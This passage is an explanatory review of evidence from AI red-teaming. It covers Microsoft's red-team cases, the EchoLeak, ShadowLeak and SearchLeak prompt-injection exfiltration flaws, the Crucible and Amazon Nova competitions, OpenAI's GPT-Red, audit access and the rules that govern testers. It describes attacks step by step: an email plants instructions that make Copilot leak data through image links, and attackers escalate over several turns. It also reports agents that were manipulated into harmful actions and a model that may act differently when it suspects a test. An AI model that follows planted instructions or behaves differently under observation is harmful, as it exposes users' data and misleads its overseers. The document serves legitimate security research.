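Kaya and colleagues could estimate how common a flaw was because they checked a random sample from a list of websites. Most other evidence about custom applications starts with a failure that somebody found. It can prove that the failure is possible, but readers can't work out how common it is without knowing how many applications that person tried.

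By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, ranging from bare models to complete assistants. That record is large enough to provide a failure rate, but Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, don't report how many products failed or how many attempts each failure took. They describe five cases that they chose. Microsoft also sells many of the products and develops PyRIT, which the paper recommends. Their account is therefore better evidence of which methods work than of how safe the products are.

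Like Apruzzese and colleagues, whom they cite, they argue that simple methods often work as well as or better than gradient searches. In one of their examples, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the instructions in a picture.

They also emphasise that an attack on a whole system can combine several small weaknesses. In one operation, testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data and got an application to reveal the names of its internal functions. The testers then planted instructions that made it write a program using those functions. When the program ran, it leaked private user data. A test of the model alone could not have found this attack, because the functions and the data belonged to the application.

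Some of Microsoft's testers act as ordinary users rather than attackers, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, and they complain that most research covers only attackers. A shop that wants to know how its bot will respond to customers could start with normal questions.

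### EchoLeak: an attacker with no access to the chatbot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's employees using their emails, files and messages. Outsiders can't open it, but in January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out how the attack worked:

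1. The attacker sent an email that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let it through.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer.
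4. The employee's browser tried to load the image and so sent the information out, through a Microsoft service that the page trusted.

The employee didn't have to click on anything and might have noticed only a broken image. The attacker never saw Copilot's answer and didn't know the attack had worked until the data arrived.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. Customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw against its customers, but outsiders can't check this because they don't have the logs.

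The original report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* by Itay Ravia (2025), also advertises Aim's own product for blocking such attacks, so Aim had a commercial reason to make the discovery sound important, including by calling it the first of its kind. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. But Ravia doesn't say how often the attack worked, and nobody can now measure that on the repaired service. Reddy and Gujral took most of their technical account from Aim, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the result.

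### Later leaks from production assistants

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring of the user's computer might not have shown it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after it was reported in June. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

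In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, which the data-protection software vendor Varonis had named SearchLeak. This time the victim had to click a link. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), the link carried instructions into Copilot's search and could expose emails, files and login codes. Phishing filters had more trouble catching the link because it pointed to a Microsoft domain. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company has fully fixed the flaw and lists no exploitation.

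The severity scores for these flaws depend on who assigns them. The US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak 7.5, while Microsoft gave it 9.3. For SearchLeak, the database also gave 7.5, but Microsoft gave 6.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft lowered its score because the victim had to click, while the database assessed the flaw as requiring no user action. Varonis called SearchLeak "critical". None of these ratings estimates how many other assistants have a similar flaw.

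Estimating that would require running the same test on a random sample of company assistants. Kaya and colleagues could sample support bots because any visitor to a public website can talk to them. Only a company's own staff can use an assistant like Copilot, so an outside researcher would need permission from every company in the sample.

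## Competitions, bug bounties and testers with privileged access

In a competition, the organizer supplies the target and invites people to attack it, so entrants don't need to seek permission separately. The organizer also decides how many messages each entrant can send, what information comes back, and what counts as a success. These rules affect which methods entrants use and what their success rates mean.

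### Typing and scripting against the same targets

Crucible is a free website where anyone can attack chatbots that Dreadnode, an AI security company, has set up as puzzles. In many puzzles, the attacker has to get a secret string, called a flag, out of the chatbot. This makes scoring easy because an answer either contains the flag or doesn't, whereas a judge of harmful content has to decide how harmful an answer is. Visitors can attack the same target through a web chat page or an API.

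Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. About a quarter of all attempts were on the hardest challenge, where 0.03% succeeded.

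The researchers then compared people who used automation with people who worked by hand. Each unit in the table is one user on one challenge. The number in the first row follows from the paper's averages.

| Approach | Number of user-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and work by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

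The 69.5% and 47.6% success rates don't show what would happen if the same person switched from typing to a script. Someone who fails by hand counts as a manual failure if they give up, but as an automated success if they then write a script that works. The manual group therefore includes most of the people who tried a challenge briefly and lost interest. People who can write attack software may also be better at attacking chatbots in general.

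The researchers had to infer from the logs who had used a script. They initially labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so the labels partly reflect how persistent the participant was. They later had two language models classify the less obvious sessions. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881.

Mulla and colleagues warn that people have more reason to automate a difficult challenge than an easy one, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. Based on the paper's figures for each challenge, people working by hand would have solved roughly 49% if they had attempted the same mix of challenges as the people using automation. Persistence and skill are more likely explanations, along with any real advantage of automation.

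It's hard to tell how many more attempts a typical automated session made than a manual one. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but 868 automated sessions at that average would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole study.

Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. But few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve by hand in 90 seconds, so this comparison also has a selection problem.

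In one example of what automation can add, a script attacked a chatbot that had access to a database and instructions to keep one table secret. The script failed 613 times. On the 614th attempt, the chatbot replied that it couldn't permit the request, then printed the table anyway, including the flag. At the pace of 50 messages an hour used earlier, 614 attempts would take more than 12 hours in a chat window. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have recorded the final reply as a failed attack.

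Crucible's solve rates don't indicate how often attacks would succeed against ChatGPT or a shop's chatbot, because Dreadnode designed the challenges to be attacked and set their difficulty. Dreadnode also invites rapid probing on the site, which might get a customer banned elsewhere.

Some competitions let entrants build the defences as well. In the contest described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), defenders wrote instructions telling a model to protect a secret and could add filters to its output. Attackers queried the defended model through an API but couldn't see the instructions, so despite their API access they were in much the same position as someone testing a custom application.

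### How a five-message limit shaped RedTWIZ

Amazon set much tighter rules for a contest in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built coding assistants meant to resist them. According to Amazon's *Trusted AI Challenge*, the top four teams would share $700,000 in cash.

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes tournaments in which every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender and could send at most five messages in each. Messages were limited to 800 tokens so that ten turns would fit in the underlying model's memory. Attackers had 45 seconds to produce each message and had to write in English or readable code. They couldn't call commercial models during a match.

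From the second tournament onward, attackers also got 200 unscored conversations with each defender to look for weaknesses. They couldn't change their software by hand between these conversations and the scored round, but it could adapt automatically.

These rules excluded several methods that work on a local model. Amazon built a new model for the contest and withheld its weights, because attackers would soon have recognised a public model and could then have run a gradient search on their own copy. The limit of five short messages left little room for pasting in a long invented conversation or trying thousands of variations. A random-looking suffix was allowed, but an attack scored nothing if the human judges couldn't recognise its malicious purpose.

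*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker from NOVA University of Lisbon that fits these limits closely. It has several attack strategies, all built around five turns. One writes all five messages in advance, starting with a harmless programming request and gradually making it more dangerous. Another, called RedTreez, stores past conversations as a tree. It labels each reply by whether it is a refusal and whether it contains code, then follows the branch that has worked best.

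A third strategy, Red-DAT, uses a small neural network to steer the attacking model. During training, the researchers penalised it for being too aggressive early in the conversation. The penalty at turn *t* was

penalty = 0.25 × (1 − (*t* − 1)/4) × *h*

where *h* is another model's estimate of how harmful the attacker's message is, from 0 to 1. An obviously harmful message could lose up to 0.25 points at the first turn, 0.125 at the third and nothing at the fifth. In a contest with ten turns, the same formula would spread the escalation over a longer conversation.

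With only 200 scored conversations per defender, the attacker also had to choose which strategies to use. RedTWIZ's planner gave each one a score after every conversation:

score = *s* + 2√(ln *n* / *m*)

Here *s* is the strategy's success rate so far, *m* is the number of times the planner has used it, and *n* is the total number of conversations. The second term favours strategies with few trials. Suppose that after 200 conversations, one strategy has succeeded in 60% of 100 trials and another in 30% of 20. Their scores are 1.06 and 1.33, so the planner tries the second one again in case its low success rate was due to chance.

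The researchers compared this planner with one that cycled through the strategies. They used three general-purpose models and judged the results with their own software.

| Target | Taking turns | Adaptive planner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 84% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 65.5% |

Adaptation helped most against Claude, where most strategies did badly. The planner used RedTreez for 136 of its 200 conversations with Claude, and 74% of those succeeded.

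RedTWIZ did much worse against the other teams' defenders. Its final scores in the three tournaments were 27.8%, 34.9% and 12.3%. The 34.9% was the second-highest score of any attacker, and the team attributes the drop to 12.3% to stronger defenders. RedTreez, its best strategy against Claude, appeared in only eight of its 1,000 scored conversations in the second tournament. After the third tournament, the researchers found that four of the five defenders often refused its role-play opening even when it was harmless. The same defenders more readily accepted messages that resembled the harmless examples Amazon had given them for training.

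The scoring rules also affected what counted as success. A program first checked the defenders' Python code for security flaws. If it found none, three cybersecurity experts judged whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request. In the second tournament, RedTWIZ scored 28.7% on the program's checks alone, while the experts confirmed only 85 successful attacks. Against one defender, RedTWIZ succeeded in 30% of conversations, but the experts confirmed none of those successes. Most of its points therefore came from getting insecure code, which developers often write by accident, rather than from getting help with an obvious cyberattack.

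To save time, the experts mostly judged the attacker's intent. If the request was malicious and the defender responded with any code, they counted the attack as successful, whether or not the code was malicious. Amazon also lowered attackers' scores for repeating similar attacks. It lowered defenders' scores for becoming less useful on normal requests; otherwise, a defender could have won by refusing everything.

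RedTWIZ uses few enough queries to be practical in a chat product. Its 400 conversations of five messages each, which cover both the probing and the scored round, would take 40 hours at 50 messages an hour. Its success rates would probably not carry over, since they ranged from 15.5% to 66% even among the defenders in a single tournament.

SiliconANGLE (2025) lists RedTWIZ among the runners-up. The competition has since moved to AI agents that carry out multi-step coding tasks, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. An attack on an agent can have consequences that text from a coding assistant can't, so results from the two editions won't be directly comparable.

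### What a bounty counts

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Some now accept reports about AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on their promises, credits Amazon for including generative AI in its vulnerability research programme.

A company that runs a bounty learns which attacks worked, but usually not how many people tried and failed. If it paid for 20 ways past a safety filter, the filter might be weak, or thousands of people might have spent months looking. A bounty can provide better evidence if the company sets a precise target, such as one prompt that gets answers to ten forbidden questions, and records every attempt and the hours spent.

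An unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret. Suppose 100 independent teams each spend a week on the filter and all fail. By the rule of three, the chance that the next similar team would succeed could be as high as about 3%. That limit applies only to teams like the ones that entered. A prize of a few thousand dollars may not attract the most capable attackers, and a criminal who has a working attack may not want to hand it over.

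### What developers can give a tester

Competitors usually attack a system from the outside. Developers can give their own staff, contractors or a government institute much more access. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can negotiate access that an ordinary customer can't buy.

With higher limits, a tester could send many requests in parallel and finish the 2,995 tries needed to look for a one-in-a-thousand failure in minutes instead of two and a half days. The developer can also keep the exact version they tested available for a second team, and promise not to close the testers' accounts. One of the Government Accountability Office's investigators had an account closed.

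Switching off the safety filters lets a tester see how much protection comes from the filters and how much from the model itself. If 60 of 100 attacks work on the model alone and three work with the filters on, the filters provide most of the protection, and the model would be dangerous if a customer got access without them. If only four attacks work on the model alone, the filters add little against that set of attacks.

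If the hidden reasoning shows that a model refused because it suspected a test, the refusal is weaker evidence about how the model would treat a real user. The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, so a tester would want to check whether the model behaves differently when the test looks more realistic.

Readers can't tell from an organization's name which kind of access its testers had. The Government Accountability Office is part of the US government, but its investigators used ordinary paid accounts. Feffer and colleagues found that private companies had sometimes given outside experts versions without guardrails. A published result should therefore state the access along with the outcome and the effort, because a 12-hour attack through a chat page and a 12-hour attack with the filters off and the reasoning visible are different evidence of how hard the product is to break.

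### GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained in-house

OpenAI has used privileged access to build an automated attacker called GPT-Red, a language model trained to find prompt injections, especially ones hidden in web pages, emails and files that an AI agent reads. Training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and training makes its rewarded behaviour more likely.

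The training pits GPT-Red against several defending models. In each round, the software chooses a task for the defender and a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as stealing simulated private data. It tests drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final attack. The software rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't control. It then runs the defender, rewarding GPT-Red if the attack works and the defender if it ignores the attack and finishes the original task. GPT-Red and the defenders learn from the results, so each side faces stronger opponents as training continues.

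Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's access to the defender "black-box" because it doesn't include the weights. But GPT-Red sometimes receives everything the defender wrote and did after reading the attack. It often receives the probabilities of the defender's tokens too, which would make its access grey-box by Casper and colleagues' definitions. Judge models also give it feedback. By contrast, someone attacking Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email, as in EchoLeak, may see nothing unless the attack succeeds.

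The experiments show how much an attacker gains from testing its drafts on the target. They used scenarios from the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection Challenge, a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents. OpenAI's models wrote new attacks against GPT-5.1 to replace the human-written ones. When GPT-5.5 could write only one attack and couldn't test it, it did about as well as the human entrants. It did considerably better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red did better still.

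That doesn't show that GPT-Red is a better red teamer than people in general. The competition had already supplied the scenarios and goals, and the researchers point out that humans may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't generate.

In a separate experiment, a model that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that sent the same number of independent attacks, and the gap widened with more queries. This is direct evidence that the formula for repeated tries can underestimate an adaptive tester's chance of success.

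The researchers also found that GPT-Red often learned only a narrow range of attacks when it trained against a single defender. An early version trained against nine defenders found attacks suited to each one, but these didn't always work on the other eight.

GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An ordinary customer could have sent the same messages, but probably wouldn't have had the simulation.

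OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model's results depend heavily on the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Replaying people's attacks from the 2025 challenge | None, after correcting one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same kind of scenario | Under 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole subject area held back from training | From 11% to almost 50%, depending on the set |

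The zero in the first row is weak evidence of safety, because people wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. The researchers tested the new attacks in the second row without the protections of a complete product, which they say makes the success rate higher than a real attacker's would be. The last row includes attacks the researchers chose for their high success rates, so its figures don't estimate how often an ordinary attack would work.

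The table could overstate GPT-5.6's robustness, because the model trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. The held-back tests reduce this concern, but GPT-Red wrote many of those attacks too. GPT-Red also had less training on multi-turn attacks and ordinary jailbreaks, so the table provides little evidence of how ChatGPT would handle a person patiently attacking it over 20 messages.

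### The case against black-box audits

An audit is a structured evaluation that others may rely on, for instance to decide whether a company has met a legal requirement. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for this purpose. As of January 2024, they knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation.

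Black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor who never types the trigger would see a normal model. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

White-box access gives an auditor stronger attacks. Resistance to an attacker who can use the model's gradients is better evidence of robustness than resistance to one who can only guess. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant capabilities, because a model that refuses every question about a dangerous subject may still have knowledge that a little further training could bring out. This matters if the company plans to sell fine-tuning or release the weights, or if somebody might steal them.

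Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, their term for information about how the company built and deployed the system. Auditors can't reliably get this information through prompts, however many they send. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the questions in a test, and the company's internal evaluations can direct the auditor to known weaknesses.

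Companies may worry that auditors will leak their model weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run whatever analysis they want through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. Auditors could also work in secure rooms and sign legal agreements. These measures would address much of the worry about leaks, although they would cost more than giving an auditor an API key.

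### Why black-box testing still has a place

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the 2024 discussion of audit access mentioned earlier, takes a more favourable view of black-box access. An auditor needs at least the ability to query a system to study how it behaves. Black-box testing applies to any model, because the auditor can send the same prompts to systems with different internal designs. It also tests the system that people actually use.

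The same model can behave differently in a chat product than through an API. GPT-4o encouraged delusions much more through the API than in ChatGPT, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as sycophantic in its chat product as through its API. An auditor who examined only the weights might therefore understand the model well and still be wrong about what users see. Black-box testing also does not require the company's cooperation, whereas a company that grants special access can attach conditions to it.

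In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor with white-box access can also do everything a black-box auditor can. The disagreement is therefore about whether queries are sufficient, and the answer depends on the claim being tested. One harmful answer in ChatGPT proves that ChatGPT can give it, but a thousand refusals don't prove that the model can't, particularly if somebody might later remove its filters or retrain it.

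GPT-Red somewhat weakens the argument that strong attacks need gradients. It found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series without seeing any weights. But the researchers didn't compare it with a gradient search given the same budget, and few auditors could afford to train an equivalent. Its success also doesn't address Casper and colleagues' other concerns, such as contaminated tests and dormant capabilities.

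The table matches each kind of access to a question it can help answer.

| Access | Question it can help answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Can a user get this answer from the product today? | Whether the model or a filter caused a refusal |
| Hosted API | How does a named model respond to controlled inputs? | Whether the chat product behaves the same way |
| High limits and a fixed version | How rare is a failure, and can another team reproduce it? | What causes the failure |
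| Filters on and off | How much protection does each layer provide? | How well the layers resist new kinds of attack |
| Reasoning and logs | What did the system read and do before it failed? | Whether the written reasoning gives the real cause |
| Fine-tuning | Can further training bring out a capability that the model normally refuses to show? | Whether ordinary users can reach it |
| Weights and gradients | Does the model resist the strongest known attacks? | How the surrounding product changes the result |
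| Training data and internal documents | Had the model already seen the test, and what problems did the developer know about? | How the finished product responds |

A tester who finds a serious failure with the filters off should try the same attack in the finished product, where a single message may be enough to show that users can trigger the failure. If that message doesn't work, the tester still has to adapt the attack to the filters before concluding that the filters are effective. Even if they are, the original finding matters to any business that uses the same model without them.

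## Terms of service, law and protection for outside testers

A provider can forbid a test that its interface makes possible. For instance, a contract determines whether a tester may use PyRIT's browser connector on a chat page.

### Scripts, safeguards and extra accounts

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. Google's general terms (2026) more narrowly prohibit automated access that violates the machine-readable instructions on its web pages.

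Programmers who use an API agree to different terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to extract data as the APIs permit. The same terms also cover ChatGPT Enterprise, so two people using ChatGPT in a browser can be under different contracts if one has a personal subscription and the other uses an employer's account.

Switching to the API solves the automation problem but doesn't make jailbreaking allowed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective November 20, 2026) apply across its products and prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers the apps and the API, and prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google counts jailbreaking, prompt injection and "adversarial prompting" as abuse, except in its own testing programmes.

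Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allows developers to lower the API's adjustable safety filters if their use requires it, though Google may review the application. Developers may not bypass the protections that remain, and a later version of the terms keeps that ban.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script on the consumer chat page | No automatic extraction of data or output | No, without explicit permission | Not against a page's machine-readable instructions |
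| Script through the API | Yes, within the API's limits | Yes, with an API key | Yes, within the API's limits |
| Jailbreak, by hand or by script | No, without an exception | No, without prior authorization | No, outside Google's testing programmes |
| Several accounts | No specific rule in the consumer terms | Not to avoid detection or get round guardrails | No fake accounts |

OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing". The policy that uses the term also allows research, evaluation and benchmarking within its other limits, so a tester can presumably measure ChatGPT's accuracy on exam questions. Questions like the ones Cantor and colleagues asked about suicide are harder to classify. They involve no jailbreak, but they do test safety, and OpenAI may not have asked for the test.

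Holding two accounts doesn't necessarily violate a provider's terms. Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send similar inputs that break its policy. It also forbids banned users from returning through another account. OpenAI's consumer terms have no clause about the number of accounts, but they forbid getting around rate limits, which would cover a tester who opened more accounts for that purpose.

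Testers who use false identities may also break the terms of service. OpenAI requires accurate registration information, and Google bars fake accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT through accounts for fictitious 13-year-olds, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule. But an adult who registers honestly may get different safeguards and can't find out what the product tells a child.

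### Permission to test somebody else's bot

Suppose a shop hires a tester to attack its support bot, which runs on Claude. The shop can authorize an attack on its own website, but Anthropic's policy also applies to the "end users of products or services integrating Claude". The tester may therefore need Anthropic's permission as well.

Anthropic's policy has an exception for security research, but it's unclear whether it applies to jailbreaking. The exception permits research on systems the tester owns, on systems whose owner has agreed, and within authorized bug bounties. It appears in the section on breaking into computer systems and is limited to "this section", while the ban on jailbreaking is in another section. Read literally, the exception covers a search for flaws in the shop's web code, but a jailbreak still requires Anthropic's authorization. A cautious tester would ask both the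 shop and Anthropic for written permission.

A user who passes one of Anthropic's verification programmes can get adjusted safeguards for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences, and may then not need to bypass a filter. Verification does not give the user permission to attack the filters.

Testers who run a model locally avoid these contracts because they aren't using the provider's service, though the model may have a licence with its own restrictions. *Escaping Alignment* used open-weight models because of terms of service, which shows that these terms can change what researchers study even when no company bans anyone.

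### Penalties and known bans

Anthropic says it may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. It also says that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the policy, which is some reassurance for people who ask borderline questions.

Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and can restrict their whole Google account after repeated ones. Someone who tests Gemini from a personal account could therefore put their email and files at risk. All three companies have an appeals process.

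The contracts also create financial risk. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses from a breach. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 normally prevents either side from claiming indirect losses such as lost profits. The customer loses that protection if it breaks the agreement's restrictions, which include a ban on bypassing safeguards.

Public cases of companies banning testers are rare. A Government Accountability Office investigator lost an account after the covert test described earlier. In January 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce frames from films. They said Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account.

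Most bans that companies publicize involve suspected abuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes OpenAI closing accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Neither these announcements nor the two cases above show how often companies ban researchers. Companies have little reason to announce such bans, and banned researchers may stay quiet, hoping to get their accounts back.

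### US computer-access law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the reading under which breaking a website's terms could exceed authorized access. The case involved a police officer who was entitled to use a licence-plate database but searched it in exchange for money. The Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

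That makes it harder to argue that a customer commits a computer crime by typing a jailbreak into their own account. A tester who uses an injection to read another customer's files is in a much weaker position, since those files are off limits. Returning after a ban is also riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court also said that violating terms of use was not enough on its own to break the Act.

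In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, and it's uncertain whether a chatbot's encouragement of delusions counts as one. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop.

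### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and industry groups asked for another for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

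The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms, such as their power to close accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't have changed.

The refusal leaves AI researchers without a dedicated exemption if a company claims that jailbreaking violates copyright law, but it doesn't mean that jailbreaking does. An exemption also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from banning them.

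### European law

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, request access to it through an API or to its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act gives no such right to independent researchers, such as a university team, who want to test the same model on their own initiative.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data to study risks to society, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. This right covers only access to data, so a researcher could obtain records of how a service behaved and still have no permission to jailbreak it.

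### Why providers restrict testing, and how researchers respond

A provider can't identify a researcher from the prompt alone, because a criminal can send the same words. Saying "I'm a researcher" can't be enough to get an exception either, because anyone could say it. The scammers in Reuters' report posed as law firms and US officials, and the Government Accountability Office's investigators got past safeguards partly by disguising the purpose of their requests.

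People can also copy a model under the pretense of evaluating it. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes, even when the outputs came from an evaluation.

Providers also have to consider load and privacy. A subscriber who sends 10,000 requests through a chat page pays the same monthly fee as one who sends ten, whereas an API customer pays for each request. Some attacks could expose other people's information, as EchoLeak might have done if someone had used it against a real company.

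Concerns about server load mostly justify rate limits, since a researcher who stays within them uses no more capacity than a busy customer might. Privacy is a strong reason to ban planting instructions in a stranger's inbox, but a weak reason to ban typing them into one's own account. Abuse that looks like research is the hardest of these problems because somebody has to vet the researchers.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. They acknowledge that companies run their own adversarial tests, but say that without independent research nobody knows whether deployed systems are safe. The rules also restrict testing most on chat products, which are what most people use. Researchers can at least automate harmless tests through an API, but the paired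 studies show that those results don't reliably carry over to chat products.

### The safe-harbor and flaw-reporting proposals

Longpre and colleagues assessed seven leading developers, and none offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. As a possible solution, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to make two promises.

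Under a legal safe harbor, the company agrees not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor protects their accounts. A black-box tester probably needs the technical safe harbor more, since a closed account ends the test immediately, whereas a lawsuit may never come.

To prevent criminals from claiming the same protection, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers qualify. This would also make it harder for a company to admit only friendly testers. Or a company could keep control of its accounts and give researchers a transparent way to appeal a suspension. Appeals require less advance vetting, but a researcher who wins one after three weeks may find the company has already changed the model.

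The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes three changes to how flaws are reported and handled. Testers would file standard reports containing the details a company needs to reproduce and assess a flaw. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them. A shared system would pass reports to every company affected.

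That last proposal would help testers report attacks that work on more than one company's models. Some of the dialogues that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues built on one open model, for example, also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Without a shared system, a tester who finds such an attack has to contact each company separately and may miss the smaller businesses that use the same models. But a central collection of working jailbreaks would also help attackers, so whoever runs it would have to control access.

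### What companies offer in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems. It covers prompt injection by third parties, data theft and harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that testers who gain access to features or data beyond their permissions should report this through the company's separate security bounty.

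OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that a search engine can easily find. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. An email attack like ShadowLeak would fit the programme well. A conversation that gradually gets ChatGPT to encourage a delusion fits less clearly, because the harm could be serious but there may be no specific fix.

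OpenAI pays for jailbreaks related to some dangers through private campaigns (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*). In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April, OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get answers to all five biological safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI chose the participants from invited experts and vetted applicants. The program covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, not the ordinary ChatGPT page.

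The participants also had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. That is a reasonable precaution when the subject is biological weapons, but the public can't use the results to judge the product unless OpenAI releases them.

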